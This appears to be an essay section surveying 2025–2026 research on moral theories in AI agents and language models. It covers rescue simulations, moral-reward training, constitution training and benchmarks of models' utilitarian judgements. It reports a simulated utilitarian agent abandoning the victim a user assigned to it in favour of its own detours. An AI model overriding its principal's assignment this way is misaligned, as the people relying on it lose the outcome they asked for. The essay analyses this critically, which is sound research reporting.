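In *Moral Rebel Agents* (September 2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo tested five agents in a simulation where these results can differ. Each agent drove a rescue vehicle over a map of 20 by 20 squares, with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 squares and a safe haven in one corner. A user assigned one of the victims to the agent. The vehicle could carry two people, and nobody could save a victim who was still waiting after 45 units of time.

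The researchers generated 1,000 maps at random and ran every agent on all of them in two conditions. In one condition, moving into a hazardous square took six units of time instead of one. In the other it took one unit, like any other move, but still counted as breaking a rule. All five agents set out to rescue the assigned victim, and they differed in what could make them change course. These are the results when hazards cost no extra time:

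| Agent | Makes detours for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Checks that it can still save the assigned victim | Share of assigned victims saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 0.633 |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | Yes, but only once | Yes | Yes | 0.811 |

The amoral agent could hardly fail, since no two squares on the map are more than 38 moves apart. The deontic agent lost the assigned victim on 189 maps. Most of these victims were probably inside a hazard zone, because the zones cover up to a fifth of the map and this agent never entered one. The hazards did no damage in this condition, so a utilitarian can fairly object that the agent's rule against entering them let these people die without protecting anyone.

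When hazards did slow the agents down, the rule helped. The amoral agent's success rate fell to 0.726 because the delays used up the time the victim had left, while the deontic agent stayed at 0.813 and the dutiful agent at 0.812. The utilitarian agent saved the assigned victim least often, entered hazardous squares most often and took the longest.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also counted everyone the agents rescued, which makes it possible to work out who paid for the detours. When hazards cost no extra time, the utilitarian-deontic agent rescued an average of 1.361 people per map and the dutiful agent 1.540. Over 1,000 maps, that gives:

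| Agent | Assigned victims saved | Other victims saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian-deontic | 507 | 854 | 1,361 |
| Dutiful | 811 | 729 | 1,540 |

These agents differ only in the check on the assigned victim and the limit of one detour. The agent with both features saved 304 more assigned victims and 125 fewer of the others. The loss was small for each of the four unassigned victims on a map, whose chance of rescue fell from about 21% to 18%.

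### Utilitarianism or a short look-ahead

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that a purely utilitarian agent puts humanitarian outcomes ahead of commitments. But when hazards cost time, the dutiful agent rescued more people on average than any other agent, including the utilitarian one. An agent that saves fewer people than it could is failing by utilitarian standards too, and the way it calculates its score helps to explain why:

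score = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

While driving, the utilitarian agent looks for victims within five squares who are not in a hazard zone. It predicts the situation just after picking up such a victim, and makes the detour if that situation scores higher than the present one. A pickup adds 50 points and five ordinary moves subtract 5, so a typical detour gains at least 45 points, and the agent will make almost every detour it considers.

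Suppose the assigned victim, John, is 20 squares away and has 24 units of time left, while Sheila is 5 squares away in the opposite direction. After picking up Sheila, the agent is 25 squares from John, who has 19 units left, so it can no longer reach him in time. But John is still alive at the pickup, so the score doesn't subtract 100 for him. The agent would have refused the detour only if John had been due to die during those five moves.

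A utilitarian agent that scored the whole mission would avoid some of these mistakes. If Max were waiting near John, and going to John first would save both of them instead of only Sheila, the agent would leave Sheila. The dutiful agent's check on John also makes it look further ahead, so its higher total may come partly from better foresight as well as from the commitment itself.

Even with better foresight, the agent wouldn't always save John. If it could rescue only one person, either choice would result in one rescue, and it would choose Sheila because she is closer. The formula leaves out the assignment to rescue John, just as the dose table left out the promise. This part of the failure, if it is one, comes from utilitarianism itself. A utilitarian could deny that being named by a user gives John a better claim than Sheila.

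The utilitarian could also say that the simulation leaves out the main benefit of assignments. In a real rescue, other crews would pass John by because they knew that a vehicle was on its way to him. With only one vehicle on the map, nobody relies on the agent, so its reliability can't raise the total by helping crews coordinate. A researcher could measure how much of the failure comes from the short look-ahead by adding a sixth agent that scores complete missions and ignores the assignment. Any cases in which that agent still abandoned John would be due to the theory.

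### Language models rewarded for the total

Language models can learn from the same kinds of moral reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a version of Google's open model Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters. It played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mostly against tit for tat. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got 4 while the cooperator got nothing. The researchers called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model couldn't just reproduce material about the game from its training data.

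Different versions of the model received the selfish, utilitarian and deontological rewards from the 2023 game experiments, but with the penalty for breaking the duty reduced from 5 points to 3. The selfish version learned to defect and the utilitarian version learned to cooperate. The deontological version soon almost never defected on partners who had just cooperated. The researchers also trained a selfish model for half the usual time and then switched it to a moral reward. In later tests, it played much like the models that had received a moral reward from the start.

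To find out what the models had learned, the researchers tested them on four new games, with new names for the moves and a partner that moved at random. In one game, the players had to defect to get the highest total, but the utilitarian model kept cooperating. It had learned to cooperate because that raised the total in the training game, and it continued even when cooperating lowered the total. A care robot trained only on afternoons when sharing was best might similarly keep splitting doses after a switch to a drug that is useless at a third of a dose.

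The deontological model hardly ever broke its rule in any of the games. But its rule was easier to transfer, since it depends only on the partner's last move and can be followed without reading the payoffs. The utilitarian model obeyed that rule just as well by always cooperating. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian model transferred poorly because cooperation was always best in training, or because the model couldn't take the partner's last move into account. A larger model trained on more varied games might do better.

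*Pedagogical Games* (2026) found that training a language model on moral rewards in purely numerical games reduced its harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%. The reduction occurred only after training on public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a common fund, and not after training on two-player games of reciprocity. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

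A reward written this way is easy to inspect and apply. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists its weaknesses as simplicity, inflexibility and an inability to adapt as needs change. The utilitarian reward also depends on what the partner received, which an agent outside a game may not be able to observe.

### Teaching a theory in words

Most moral choices don't come with a table of payoffs. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026), released in November 2025, presents a method for training a model on written dilemmas instead. An and Du started with 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. They asked a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, to reason through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and treated its choices as the correct answers for those theories. They then trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, to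 follow one theory each.

The training used 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. A copy earned 3 points for choosing its theory's option, lost 1 point for choosing the other and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that was associated with the theory, up to 2 points. This bonus couldn't make a wrong choice more rewarding than a right one, but it rewarded the copy for sounding like a utilitarian or a deontologist. The written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how the copy reached its decisions.

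The test used 50 other dilemmas from the same collection, with no mention of any theory in the instructions. For each theory, An and Du calculated how often the model chose the theory's option, and converted the results into scores that add up to 1:

score for theory f = e^(s_f / τ) / Σ e^(s_g / τ)

Here s_f is the share of choices that fit theory f, the sum runs over all three theories, and τ controls how strongly the conversion magnifies differences. Before this training, the model scored 0.207 for utilitarianism, 0.207 for deontology and 0.586 for virtue ethics. The utilitarian copy scored 0.964 for utilitarianism, and the deontological copy scored 0.657 for deontology. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement.

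With τ at 0.1, a model that chose the utilitarian option in 70% of cases and the other theories' options in 30% would score 0.965, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer 96% of the time. The published figures are also the best scores each copy reached on the test dilemmas at any point during training. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then got worse.

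The answers are also debatable. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy can't fight now but soon will be able to, and the answer counted as utilitarian is to kill him. Many utilitarians would disagree, since an army that kills the wounded gives its enemies a reason never to surrender. The utilitarian copy learned Claude's idea of a utilitarian, and the test shows it could apply this idea to similar cases it hadn't seen.

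A builder can also train a model with a *constitution*, a written set of principles that a model uses to criticise and rewrite answers. For *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (June 2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues wrote constitutions based on several ethical outlooks, including consequentialism and deontology. They first trained Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, to be helpful without regard for safety. A much larger model then rewrote its answers to harmful requests according to each constitution, and they trained copies of the small model on the rewritten answers.

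Some copies learned from many kinds of harmful request and others only from requests about harassment or about illegal acts. The researchers then sent the copies 240 harmful requests from a standard safety test. They also asked the copies whether they would endorse 100 statements typical of utilitarians and 100 typical of deontologists. The training had included no questions of this kind.

| Training | Harmful answers | Agreement with utilitarian statements | Agreement with deontological statements |
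|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 92.1% | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, many kinds of harm | 7.8% | 82% | 13% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 18.5% | 84% | 32% |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 13.3% | 75% | 56% |
| Deontological, many kinds of harm | 6.3% | 16% | 63% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 22.8% | 35% | 96% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 10.2% | 60% | 94% |

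The safety results can't show that a model has adopted a particular theory, because all the constitutions favour refusing to help with harassment or theft. The models' agreement with moral statements is better evidence. A model trained only on consequentialist answers to requests about harassment became much more likely to agree with utilitarian statements in general. The effect was less specific to utilitarianism after training on illegal acts, when the model trained on consequentialist answers still agreed with more than half of the deontological statements.

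The copies may have learned a theory's vocabulary as well as its views. The deontological constitution attributes inviolable moral standing to persons, and a copy trained on it used that phrase in an answer about developing a virtuous character. The test measures only which statements a model agrees with. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that an organisation that buys a "utilitarian" agent should get one that behaves as a utilitarian in many kinds of situation, but the test doesn't establish this.

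### What models say without moral training

Researchers have also tested language models not trained to follow a particular moral theory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces this work to tests in 2020 of whether a model could predict people's moral judgements. It reports that larger models broadly agree with people about whom a self-driving car should save, but give nearly the same answer every time where people are divided. Their answers also vary with the language of the question.

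In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models from 2023 and 2024 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes in people. Part of it concerns *impartial beneficence*, or helping everyone equally even when it requires personal sacrifice. One statement is that it is wrong to keep money you don't need if you could give it to an effective charity. The rest concerns *instrumental harm*, such as accepting the deaths of innocent people if more people are saved overall. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7.

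| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |

A consistent utilitarian would score high on both scales. Ten of the 14 models that answered consistently about beneficence favoured it more than the public did, and nine of the 11 that answered consistently about harm opposed it more than the public did. So most of these models' answers supported utilitarianism's demands for generosity but opposed its permission to sacrifice people. The largest models scored closer to the public on beneficence, or below it. The pattern was similar on 90 new statements written with GPT-4 and checked by experts.

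Later work shows that the wording of a question can easily change the result. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that one of OpenAI's reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and asked whether smarter models were becoming more utilitarian. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and three other models, and varied the wording. Himmelreich asked the models about pulling a lever to save five people (the trolley question) and about pushing someone onto the track (the footbridge question). The table shows how often each model chose to sacrifice one person when the question only named the dilemma and when it described it in full.

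| Model | Trolley, named | Trolley, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

In most of its answers to "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o refused to choose or gave no clear answer, apparently because it treated the question as a request for advice. Its 14% therefore doesn't show that it rejected pulling the lever. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's perfect record is also suspect, because it kept answering yes even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of yes and no.

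GPT-4o's answers also varied by date. It answered yes 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% of the time on 14 March, although the question and the model version were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the systems it runs around the model. The reasoning models' answers to the trolley question varied less than GPT-4o's but were no more utilitarian once the question was clear. They were more willing than GPT-4o to push someone off the footbridge, but only with some wordings. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3 from April 2025, so the percentages describe systems that newer ones have overtaken. Because the answers depended on wording, any test that asks each question in only one way calls for caution.

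*CORDA*, a set of tests from August 2026, found that nearly all the models it covered avoided causing direct harm by default, even when this increased the total harm, and judged by totals only when explicitly told to. Although this seems to be the opposite of the trolley results, the footbridge answers follow the same pattern, since pushing someone is a more direct harm than diverting a trolley. A builder can't make a model reliably utilitarian just by telling it to minimise total harm. The models followed that instruction inconsistently, because they had to compare proportions of people harmed across several actions.

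Another weakness of well-known dilemmas as tests is that a model may have read the expected answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), a comparison of five leading models from May 2026, warns that developers may include its scenarios in future training data. It advises against treating later models' answers to them as evidence of how those models handle unfamiliar cases.

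### Groups of models

Developers increasingly have several models work on a task together, and a group may judge differently from its members. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model rated the acceptability of harmful acts on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then in a group with one or two copies of itself. The group discussed each dilemma over six rounds and tried to agree.

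In groups, all six models became more accepting of directly harming one person to help others, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across the models, joining a group raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch. Human groups also become more accepting of such sacrifices, and a recent study attributes this to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the explanation for the models' shift seemed to differ from one model to another.

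A higher rating for a sacrifice does not necessarily show more concern for total welfare. Himmelreich points to research in which people who endorsed sacrificing others were sometimes more self-centred or antisocial than average, which is the opposite of utilitarian impartiality. Even if the cause is unclear, the result is worrying for builders, because three copies of a medical adviser that consult one another could be more willing to harm a patient than the single copy that was tested.

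### What models do when morality is costly

A model loses nothing by giving the moral answer to a question about a dilemma. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in repeated games where the moral choice usually earned less. In one story, the model runs a company that can train its product on data obtained by violating users' privacy. In others, it can misreport earnings to a business partner or use a cheaper process that harms the environment. The other player either always cooperated or always defected, and in some games a model that earned too little was eliminated. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal.

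The table shows how often each model cooperated in games without a moral story and in games with one. For the public goods games, the figure is the share of its money that the model contributed. The last column shows how much of the available payoff the model earned in the games with a story.

| Model | Cooperation, no story | Cooperation, moral story | Payoff, moral story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 24.4% |
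| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 49.3% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 91.5% |

The moral story made every model more cooperative, but none chose the moral option consistently. A model's answers to dilemmas would have predicted these choices poorly. For example, o3-mini always chose to save the five in Himmelreich's trolley questions but cooperated less than half the time here.

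These games test whether a model will give up a reward to behave well, not whether it is a utilitarian. Suppose 100 new customers are available in the privacy story. If both companies respect privacy, they get 50 each. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival gets 25, so the total is still 100. A utilitarian who counted only the customers each company gained would see no loss. The violation harms the people whose data the company used, but the payoffs leave them out. A test for utilitarianism would have to include those people's welfare in the total.

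Language models that agree about what is right can still differ in what they would choose for themselves. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two copies of GPT-4o on choices in economic games, one to maximise its own payoff and the other to balance its payoff with a Kantian concern for how things would go if everyone acted the same way. Both copies said that a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident should save more lives, so a tester who asked only this question would have taken both for utilitarians. But when they were asked how willing they would be to buy a car that would save more lives, the self-interested copy became less willing if family members would be passengers, while the Kantian copy's answer stayed the same.
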